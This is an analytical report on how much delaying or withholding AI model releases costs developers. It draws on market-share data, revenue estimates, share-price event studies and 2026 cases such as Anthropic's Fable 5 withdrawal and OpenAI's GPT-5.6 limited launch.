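A large company may need weeks or months to change models. It has to check that the new one works with its data and software, and may need approval from its lawyers and security staff. It may also have promised to spend a certain amount with its current supplier.

Customers that spend more on models also have more reason to switch quickly. If testing and installing a new model costs $50,000, a company that would save $100,000 a week by switching recovers the cost in less than four days, while one that would save $500 a week needs almost two years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why models lose share fastest in programming, where the largest buyers process trillions of tokens a week. Large customers therefore aren't always slow to switch. Microsoft, for instance, has built its own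 software so that it can switch between models.

Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, but they had no data on how much more slowly. The nearest evidence comes from AI Ping, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of its requests from the last three months of 2025 and found that older models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, were still in regular use after newer Qwen models had come out.

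According to Li and colleagues, a plausible reason is that customers had already tested the old version and adapted their instructions to it. But they looked at one period instead of following customers over time, so they can't say how long the old versions stayed in use or who was using them. Open models are also a special case, because customers can keep running one after its developer has lost interest in it.

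Customers of closed models can't keep using the same model forever. Zhang and colleagues note that Microsoft's cloud service normally retires an OpenAI model 18 months after launch. Even the most cautious customer then has to test a replacement, which gives other developers a chance to compete.

Customers who switch slowly mostly help a developer that delays a model, because existing customers are unlikely to leave within a few weeks. They also wouldn't have adopted the new model on its first day, so the developer loses less revenue by releasing it late. The risk is that the delay coincides with a customer's decision about which developer to use. If companies sign one-year contracts, spread evenly over the year, about 6 per cent of the contracts come up for renewal in any three-week period. A developer that loses one of these customers may have to wait a year for a chance to win it back.

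### Time at the top

Models fall out of the top rankings much faster than their developers do. Borri and colleagues checked how many of the ten models with the highest spending on OpenRouter were still in the top ten some weeks later, and did the same for developers. The table gives averages for the last 90 days of their data, which end in April 2026.

| Still in the top ten by spending | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
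|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Developers | 92% | 87% | 80% |

First place among developers was even more stable. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues examined for this comparison, with between a third and two thirds of the total. It rarely reached first place by releasing first, as its typical frontier version came out one week after a rival's.

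This is good evidence that a developer can release slightly later than its competitors and still lead the market. It is weaker evidence about longer delays, because Anthropic released eight frontier versions in that period and never went long without a release. Its customers may also have stayed for reasons unrelated to timing, such as how well its models write code.

Test scores show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 releases that substantially improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The typical lead was 0.51 units in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Developers often released further models during that year, so these figures describe the company's lead, and a single model's would be shorter. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer's underlying ability loses value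 only a fifth to a sixth as fast as any one version does.

Being above the leaders' average is also easier than being the best. About eleven new versions in the top tenth for capability arrived each year, so a model could lose first place within weeks.

### Whether a model earns back its cost

OpenAI probably didn't recover the cost of developing GPT-5 while it was the company's main model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion between the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the launch of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Running the models cost about $4 billion, and salaries, marketing and other operating costs used up roughly all of the remaining $2 billion or so in gross profit.

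OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launching GPT-5. At the same rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to cover that spending, but it had only four. Competition helped shorten that time, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

The calculation is rough. No public figures separate GPT-5's revenue from that of OpenAI's other products, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything the company sold in those months, including access to GPT-4o. It is also debatable how much research spending to assign to one model, because some of the $5 billion paid for work that OpenAI could reuse in later models, and some of the research behind GPT-5 happened before those four months.

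Amodei has argued that models pay for themselves. In his example, which Dubach quotes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The company still reports a loss in 2024 because it is spending $1 billion on the next model. This could explain some of Anthropic's losses. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI, which left about $1.8 billion after the cost of running its models. It spent $4.1 billion on training, much of it presumably for models that would earn money later.

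But timing doesn't explain the result for GPT-5, because Sevilla and colleagues compared its profits with spending that came before it. The disagreement is mostly about which costs to include. For ten closed models, Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost of only the final training run. Assuming a gross margin of 60 per cent, the typical model earned 2.6 times that cost over its lifetime, with a range of 0.1 to 28 times. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on computing for research in 2025 as on the final training runs of the models they released that year. A model can therefore easily earn back the cost of its final training run and still not earn enough to cover the research behind it.

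Developers' finances have improved since then. But even in Anthropic's first profitable quarter, training and staff costs took up most of the revenue left after paying to run the models, according to the investor Tunguz. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing about fourfold each year. Anthropic therefore needs each new generation of models to bring in far more than the last.

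A model that fails to repay its development cost can still be worth releasing soon. OpenAI had already spent the $5 billion by August 2025, and GPT-5 also helped it attract customers and investors for later models. Its gross profit averaged about $500 million a month over the next four months. A month's delay would probably have cost it much less than that, because most of its customers could have kept paying for GPT-4o and its other models.

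## How investors react to late, rushed and postponed releases

A company's share price usually falls when it announces that a product will be late. In the best-known study of such announcements, companies lost about 5 per cent of their value on average. There is much less evidence on AI developers, and it is mixed. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value in one day in February 2023, after it hurriedly introduced its first chatbot. Meta's shares fell about 2 per cent when a newspaper reported that its largest model would be late. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day it postponed training its next model, in November 2026.

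Because a share price depends on expected earnings over many years, it can in principle reflect costs that this month's sales figures don't show, such as the permanent loss of customers. But it is hard to tell how much of a price change the delay caused.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the wider market explains. The researcher first looks at ordinary trading days before the news, often 100 to 250 of them, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market. This gives an expected return for the day of the news:

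expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

A return here is the percentage change in price over the day. *β* measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and *α* is its average daily drift, usually close to zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

Suppose a developer's shares normally move 1.5 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent, and on average don't move when the market is flat. The developer announces a delay, and its shares fall 5 per cent on a day when the market falls 2 per cent. The expected return is −3 per cent, so the abnormal return, the part not due to the market's fall, is −2 per cent. If the company was worth $500 billion before the announcement, that is a loss of $10 billion.

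That could still be chance. If the share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, moves of 2 points or more in either direction happen on about a third of days. But if 100 companies announced delays and their abnormal returns averaged −2 per cent, chance would be a very poor explanation, because the typical error in the average would be only 0.2 points. Event studies therefore measure the average effect of many announcements much more precisely than the effect of one.

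Other news on the same day causes a similar problem. Unrelated good and bad news mostly cancels out across 100 companies, but not for a single company. If the developer in the example also lost a lawsuit that took 3 per cent off its value, the delay must have added 1 per cent, and the original reading was wrong even about the direction. Researchers often drop such days, but if the two pieces of news came hours apart, they can compare prices within the day instead.

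Share prices also react only to surprises. If a delay will cut a company's value by 4 per cent and investors already thought it 50 per cent likely, the shares fall only about 2 per cent when the company confirms it. Researchers can start measuring a few days earlier to include leaks and stop a few days later to include slow reactions, but more unrelated news affects the price over a longer period.

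### What late products cost other companies

*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, 1997) studied 101 announcements in which companies said a promised product would be late. The average abnormal return was −5.25 per cent. Companies in more competitive industries lost more, and companies that sold many different products lost less.

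If that pattern holds, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic should suffer more than Google, because it faces close rivals and depends almost entirely on its models.

The average fall of 5.25 per cent is surprisingly large. For a company worth $1 trillion with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be $52.5 billion, more than a year's revenue. Losing all revenue for six weeks would cost the company less than $6 billion. Investors who reacted that strongly to a six-week delay would have to believe that it did lasting damage or revealed a bigger problem.

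A missed release date often reveals a bigger problem. When a company says its product isn't ready, investors may conclude that the engineering is going badly and that later products will be late too. They have less reason to conclude this when a developer holds back a working model for safety tests. But the developer has to convince them that testing is the real cause of the delay, because a developer with a disappointing model would also prefer to blame safety.

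The average is probably too high for an ordinary safety delay, for two reasons. The companies in the sample had told the public when to expect the product, whereas AI developers seldom commit to a date far in advance. Companies are also more likely to announce a delay formally, and newspapers to report it, when the product matters a lot to earnings, so the sample would have missed most short delays of minor products.

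*The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* (Hendricks and Singhal, 2008) examined about 450 delays and found that the companies' profitability also suffered, so the losses were more than a passing mood among investors. Part of the drop in profitability may again come from whatever made the product late.

### Bard and Alphabet's lost $100 billion

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. It planned to give the chatbot to trusted testers first and to the public some weeks later. The next day, Microsoft demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model.

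On Wednesday, Reuters reported that Google's chatbot Bard had wrongly claimed in an advertisement that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Google's event in Paris that day offered little new about Bard. Alphabet's shares closed 7.7 per cent lower, which cut the company's value by about $100 billion.

The table compares Alphabet's shares with the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies. The last column is a simple abnormal return that assumes a *β* of 1.

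| Date | Event | Alphabet | Nasdaq | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Google announces Bard | −1.8% | −1.0% | −0.8 |
| 7 February | Microsoft shows the new Bing | +4.6% | +1.9% | +2.7 |
| 8 February | Report of the error; Paris event | −7.7% | −1.7% | −6.0 |
| 9 February | No comparable announcement | −4.4% | −1.0% | −3.4 |

The timing of the fall fits the common explanation that one wrong answer caused it, but Microsoft's experience doesn't. Within a week, the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that Microsoft's own demonstration had contained several errors, including misstated figures from a company's financial report, yet Microsoft's shares didn't fall. If investors had simply been punishing mistakes, both companies' shares should have fallen.

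Investors probably weren't reacting to Google's lateness on 8 February, because everyone had known since November that OpenAI had a popular chatbot and Google did not. Alphabet's shares had even risen the day before, when Microsoft showed that it was ahead. At most, the error and the thin Paris event suggested that Google would need longer to catch up than investors had thought.

The threat to search explains the size of the fall best. Search advertising brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue, and Microsoft had very little of that market to lose. Microsoft's Nadella told the Financial Times that AI would permanently lower profit margins in search. If losing Google's dominance in search would halve Alphabet's value, a fall of 7.7 per cent would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of that loss by about 15 percentage points. One bad advertisement could plausibly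 have that effect if it made them doubt that Google was ready to respond.

These readings overlap and can't be separated using daily prices. The wrong answer mattered more because Google was behind, which itself mattered more because its main business was at risk. Google had also hurried, and CNBC reported that employees internally criticised the announcement as rushed and botched. The case is therefore evidence against both a very long delay in a new market, which left Google exposed, and rushing to make up for one.

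Alphabet's shares fell further in February, but by 6 April they had risen above their closing price from the day before the $100 billion fall, while the Nasdaq was roughly where it had been. Google had released Bard to the public in the meantime, though its large gains in users came much later. The recovery doesn't prove that investors overreacted, since they may have learned things in those two months that made Google's position look better.

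### Late models at Meta and a late assistant at Apple

On 15 May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, from early summer to the autumn or later. Meta's shares fell 2.4 per cent and the Nasdaq 0.2 per cent, so the abnormal return was about −2.2 per cent. This is the closest case to a delayed frontier model at a listed company, but the delay wasn't for safety testing. According to the report, engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Investors therefore learned at the same time that the model was late and that it was weak. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising, so a fall of even 2 per cent suggests that investors cared about its AI work for more than the sales of one model.

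Apple's case shows how much the measured reaction can depend on which days are counted. On Friday 7 March 2025, the company said that a more capable version of its Siri assistant, which it had already advertised, would take longer than planned. Its shares rose 1.6 per cent that day, 0.9 points more than the Nasdaq. On Monday they fell 4.9 per cent while the Nasdaq fell 4 per cent, which left the two-day abnormal return at about zero. Apple then did much worse than the market on Tuesday and Wednesday, trailing the Nasdaq by almost 6 points over the four days.

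Apple's share price over the first two days suggests that investors didn't care about the delay, but by the fourth day the fall was as large as Hendricks and Singhal's average. The later fall may well have included a delayed response, since analysts had started to lower their forecasts for iPhone sales. But investors were also worried that week about new American tariffs, and Apple makes most of its devices abroad.

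A release that goes wrong can be expensive too. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google suspended the feature on a Thursday, but Alphabet's shares hardly moved until the following Monday, when they fell 4.4 per cent in an almost flat market. That gap makes it harder to attribute the fall to the suspension itself, though criticism of Google had grown over the weekend. Google had to withdraw only one feature, and more testing would probably have caught the fault before launch.

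### How shares move when new models come out

If investors value new models, shares should rise around releases, and a delay should postpone the gain. Borri and colleagues tested whether shares rise around releases across the stock market. They estimated how closely each American company's share price had followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. They then compared the fifth of companies that followed it most closely with the fifth that followed it least closely, around the time of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

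From the day of a release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies gained 1.7 per cent more than the least exposed. After adjusting for other influences on returns, such as a company's size and recent performance, the gap was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant. The reaction to 36 releases by other developers was smaller. Borri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang that found a gap of about 5 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, when investors had far more to learn.

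Part of the 1.7 per cent would have appeared without any release, because the most exposed companies gained 0.34 per cent more than the least exposed even in weeks with no frontier release. The gap also began to open several days before a release, so investors may have expected many of these models. Both findings suggest that a single launch on its expected date changes investors' beliefs only modestly.

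The results also give little evidence about who would bear the cost of a delay. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 index was AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, and the least exposed was the vaccine maker Moderna. Companies like AppLovin may gain when AI improves, whichever developer improves it. If one developer is late and customers use a rival's model instead, these companies could do just as well while the late developer loses sales. Measuring that loss would require the developers' own share prices, but until recently the two leading specialist developers were both private.

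### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he said the time would go into security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

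The shares had closed at $91.88 on the previous trading day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that they rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent.

The wider market's rise explains little of Anthropic's gain. The Nasdaq rose 1.45 per cent that day, so Anthropic's abnormal return is 14.4 per cent if its *β* is 1, and 13 per cent if it is 2. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, rose 7.4 per cent on the same day. Measured against Alphabet, Anthropic's excess return is smaller, at 8.5 percentage points.

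Anthropic has been listed too briefly to tell how unusual such a move is. Its shares had only five daily returns between the first close and the announcement, far too few to estimate *β* or the normal size of unexplained moves, and those five were large. Each row of the table shows the change in Anthropic's closing price and in the Nasdaq since the row above. Some of the prices were calculated from reported percentage changes.

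| Date | Anthropic's close | Change | Nasdaq's change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | | | First day of trading |
| 25 November | $82.79 | −14.8% | −1.2% | Shares slip below the offer price of $83 |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | +2.3% | AI and chip shares recover |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.45% | Delay announced; cryptography results appear |
| 3 December | About $121 | +13.7% | +1.2% | Technology companies call for stronger encryption |

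The first day was just as erratic. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and lost much of their opening gain by the close. They then lost about 15 per cent in four trading days. On 27 November, before the announcement, they rose 11 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). After such a week, a move of 14 points relative to the market looks less remarkable. 정 thinks bargain hunters were still buying on 30 November because the shares had fallen below the offer price.

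Major unrelated news also came out that day. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 30 November, four papers appeared on weaknesses in a type of cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, and Anthropic said an internal Claude research model had discovered the results. Investors could easily have taken this as a sign that Anthropic had a very capable model it hadn't yet sold. Shares in security companies also jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9 per cent and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1 per cent.

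Prices within the day suggest that the delay doesn't explain all of the gain. The first trade was at $96.63, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), so the shares gained $4.75 by the opening and another $9.82 afterwards. Two thirds of the gain therefore came after trading began, although Nolan's account implies that the announcement was already public by then. Some investors may have needed time to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, but the later gain could also have come from the cryptography news or from traders following the rising price.

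The essay itself contained other news. Amodei proposed industry-wide limits, and if the essay made investors expect them, they may have been pricing in a delay across the industry, which could protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and would wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to develop the next one.

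정's article mentions the view that the stronger safety measures made investors trust Anthropic more. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because Anthropic's value grew by about $190 billion in one day, by 정's figures, and six weeks of extra caution seems unlikely to be worth close to that. Investors may have had little reason to sell, since the delay didn't take any product off the market and any effect on sales was months away.

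The case provides modest evidence against a large penalty. If the delay had taken 5 per cent off Anthropic's value, as in the average case that Hendricks and Singhal studied, other news would have had to add about 19 points relative to the market. That could have happened on a day like this one, but the result is easier to explain if the penalty was small or zero.

The shares did not fall back over the next few days. They closed at $111.78 on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). On 3 December they rose another 8.3 per cent to a record close, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). By then, investors were reacting to other things, including a joint statement from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others calling for a faster move to new encryption standards. On 4 December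 the price touched $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). AI shares in general also did badly that day.

Anthropic postponed the start of training, so the case doesn't show how investors would react if it held back a finished model. They could see a finished model's test scores, compare it with what rivals were selling and estimate the missing revenue for the current quarter. If the model hasn't been trained yet, they can hope the developer will make up the time, although a late start can also delay later models.

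### Developers without a share price

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares when they limited access to new models in the summer of 2026. The public sees a new valuation of a private developer only when it sells shares to investors, perhaps once or twice a year. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, then sold shares to the public in November. The change in price between those dates reflects six months of revenue growth, new models, government restrictions and market shifts.

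Comparing a company's valuations between funding rounds would not reveal the effect of a delay. Suppose a company's value would have doubled between two rounds, but a delay made it 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The value would still rise by 94 per cent, and nobody outside the company could tell that it would have risen more without the delay.

A private developer also negotiates its valuation with a small group of investors, who may know about a delay long before the public does. These investors often get special terms, such as being repaid first if someone buys the company, so a high headline valuation can partly reflect those terms. But private investors can also ask to see the unreleased model and the test results, so they are better able to tell a safety delay from an engineering failure.

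News about a private developer sometimes moves its suppliers' share prices. On 4 December 2026, shares in Oracle, Broadcom and CoreWeave fell sharply after reports that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months. Revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 per cent below the company's target for the quarter, after a muted response to GPT-6.2 (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). The fall followed a disappointing release rather than a delay. Suppliers' shares are a noisy guide to OpenAI's value. Nvidia fell 7.8 per cent on the same day, partly because of a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

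A lower valuation costs a developer money only when it sells shares. If a developer raises $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, including the new money, the new investors get 5 per cent of the company. If a delay has cut the valuation to $950 billion, they get 5.26 per cent. The extra 0.26 per cent is worth about $2.5 billion, far less than the $50 billion fall in the valuation. A developer that has just raised money, as Anthropic had in November 2026, can ignore a temporary fall, but the same delay can cost a developer much more if it needs new money within weeks.

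## What happened when releases were held back in 2026

Between June and the end of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew a new model, limited its release or paused work on it five times. The first two interruptions, which have the best data, each lasted less than three weeks and did little visible damage. Anthropic's share of spending on one marketplace fell by four percentage points while its best model was off sale, and recovered the next month. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly once it could sell GPT-5.6 freely. Revenue stalled in the autumn after the company gave up a release planned for October, though the missing model is one of several possible reasons.

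These events are natural experiments, in which researchers compare figures before and after a change they didn't control. A company may choose to delay a model because it is weak, and a weak model would have sold badly anyway. Government orders mostly avoid this problem, since officials stepped in because the models were strong. But an order can alarm customers in a way that a planned test would not.

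| What the developer held back | Dates | Who decided | Length | Still on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | US Commerce Department | 19 days | Opus 4.8 and older Claude models |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 12 June to 26 June for some users, 1 July for the rest | US Commerce Department | 14 to 19 days | As above |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 13 days | GPT-5.5 and older models |
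| Some work on GPT-6 Astra | August | OpenAI | About two weeks | GPT-5.6 |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | 11 days | Everything already released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | OpenAI | Replaced by GPT-6.2 in November | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |

### Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it had more safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

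The order came after Amazon researchers got information from Fable 5 about how to carry out a cyberattack (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

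Fable 5 had caught on quickly in its few days on sale. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to different developers' models. By the fourth day, the gateway was sending 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 it sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

Anthropic could keep some of this revenue because Opus 4.8 was still available. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and Opus cost $25, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Anthropic therefore kept half the revenue from a customer who went back to Opus and used as many tokens, but none from a customer who went to a rival.

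### Where customers went in June

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June. It returned to 65.1 per cent in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. The timing fits a temporary loss caused by the withdrawal, but a swing of four points isn't unusual, since the share was also about 61 per cent in April, when nobody had withdrawn anything.

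Total spending on Vercel's gateway grew by 27 per cent in June, so Anthropic's sales there must have risen by about 19 per cent even though its share fell. OpenAI's share of spending rose from 13.3 to 16.1 per cent, while its share of tokens fell. Its customers were apparently giving it less but more expensive work, as one would expect if some of Fable 5's users had moved to OpenAI's best model. This is a guess, because Vercel's figures don't track individual customers.

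The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used daily OpenRouter data to argue that the withdrawal did more lasting harm. The table gives its figures for each developer's share of the tokens that models read. GLM-5.2 is an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Week | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% |
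| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

The post puts Anthropic's loss of share at 3.1 percentage points, measured from the week of 9 June, when Fable 5's launch had lifted that share. Measured from the week before the launch, the loss is 1.5 points. Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was still about 23 per cent higher than in that first week, because the whole market had grown by a third.

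Anthropic's share could have fallen that much without the order. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a developer that releases nothing new loses about 4 per cent of its remaining share each week. At that rate, Anthropic's share would have fallen from 19.1 per cent to about 17 per cent in three weeks.

The daily figures are also evidence that customers who lost Fable 5 did not rush to Z.ai. Its older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, but only 36 to 50 billion a day in the three days after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Two of those days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, which was a tenth of Fable 5's price, according to the post. A cheap, strong new model would probably have won users that week anyway, and Google and DeepSeek also lost share, though they had withdrawn nothing. The withdrawal may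 still have helped GLM-5.2 by removing the best alternative.

### What the withdrawal did to Anthropic's revenue

Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May and $65 billion in July. Hammond writes that growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's decision, and then rebounded.

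The quarterly accounts suggest that the loss of revenue was fairly small. Early figures put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as growth of 45 per cent. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, about 6 per cent above Anthropic's forecast of $10.9 billion, even though the company spent the last 18 days of the quarter without its best model. June was probably a better month than May. If both months had brought in $3.9 billion, May's rate, April's revenue would have been $3.8 billion, almost as much as May's, which is unlikely for a company growing this fast.

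Anthropic's net loss of sales over the 19 days can be estimated very roughly at $160 million, or 1.4 per cent of the quarter's revenue. By August, Fable 5 accounted for about 11 per cent of what American businesses spent on Anthropic's tools, according to data that Hammond cites from the payments company Ramp. If it had reached that share immediately in June, with Anthropic's revenue running at about $56 billion a year, it would have brought in around $320 million over the 19 days. Customers who went back to Opus 4.8 would have replaced perhaps half of that. The net loss would be higher if many customers took their work elsewhere, or if Fable 5 would have been more popular in its first weeks than in August.

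Growth slowed later in the year, but mostly after Fable 5 had returned. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion in the final accounts, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). July brought in about $5.4 billion of that revenue, which leaves an average of $5.8 billion for August and September, only 7 per cent more.

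Some customers may have tried other models in June and moved their work in August. Mowshowitz offers more direct explanations: users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive, and Fable 5 had a problem with data retention. Anthropic's policy was to keep Fable users' data for 30 days, which some businesses wouldn't accept. Hammond blames the Trump administration for the retention rules, but Anthropic had already described them in its 12 June statement as its own policy for catching misuse.

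Rijo attributes the operating loss to $5 billion of short-term computing. Companies buy short-term computing when they have too little capacity, so Fable 5's chips probably didn't sit idle in June.

### A model that came back changed

FutureSearch reports that Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported attack in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also sent some ordinary programming requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and some users complained that the model had become worse. Others objected that subscribers would soon be able to use only half of their weekly allowance on it. These complaints were about Anthropic's safeguards and pricing, so a delay that left the product unchanged wouldn't have caused them.

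Fable 5's modest popularity afterwards is also weak evidence about the effect of the 19 days. Analysts and investors told Hammond that politics had become secondary to price and performance in customers' choices. Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5 came out on 24 July and overtook Fable 5 in business spending within a month.

The order may have hurt Anthropic more through what it implied about future models. The company warned in its share prospectus that similar government action could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). At least one customer sued the government over access. The order would have shut out its employees in Canada, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give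 federal officials its frontier models before release, so it may face a wait, though a shorter one, before each release.

FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, tried to estimate the cost of this risk by comparing its forecasts for Anthropic from before and after the order. Its central estimates stayed at $93 billion a year for revenue in May 2027 and near $1.1 trillion for the company's market value. But the market value it gave Anthropic a one-in-ten chance of falling below dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's judgements, not prices anybody paid, but it is plausible that a short interruption changed the expected result very little and made a bad result look more likely while nobody knew when it would end.

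### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The government intervened before OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which makes this case a better guide to the cost of testing. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). OpenAI agreed but objected to the process becoming permanent. On 26 June it gave roughly 20 approved customers access to the model, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

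Sam Altman had told staff that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The White House cleared the model in early July, and OpenAI set the launch for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The wait was about as long as OpenAI had expected. In the meantime, customers could use GPT-5.5 and knew that a better model was coming within weeks, which gave them a reason not to sign up with a competitor.

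OpenAI was also lucky that Fable 5, the best model from its main rival, Anthropic, was off the market for the first five days of the limited release. That left only eight days when Anthropic could sell its best model and OpenAI could not. Open models such as GLM-5.2 were available throughout.

OpenAI's business picked up sharply once GPT-5.6 was on general sale. By late August, its revenue was more than $40 billion a year, up 35 per cent since the start of July, and people familiar with the figures told Hammond that the new model had boosted the company's performance. Anthropic had planned to end subscribers' included access to Fable 5 but extended it to 19 July. Willison (2026) attributed the extension to competition from GPT-5.6, which was clearly in the same class.

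Such a strong launch suggests that the 13 days did no serious lasting harm. It also means that OpenAI lost some revenue by waiting. Growth of 35 per cent to $40 billion is an increase of about $10.4 billion a year, or $28 million a day. If GPT-5.6 caused all of that growth, and the delay pushed the whole increase back 13 days, OpenAI lost about $370 million in revenue. The true loss is probably lower, because the company would have grown somewhat without a new model and would have had to pay for computing to serve the extra customers. Even $370 million is less than 1 per cent of a year's revenue at the August rate.

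### Two pauses in OpenAI's training

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* called it possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. An Axios report earlier that month described a two-week pause in part of the model's reinforcement learning.

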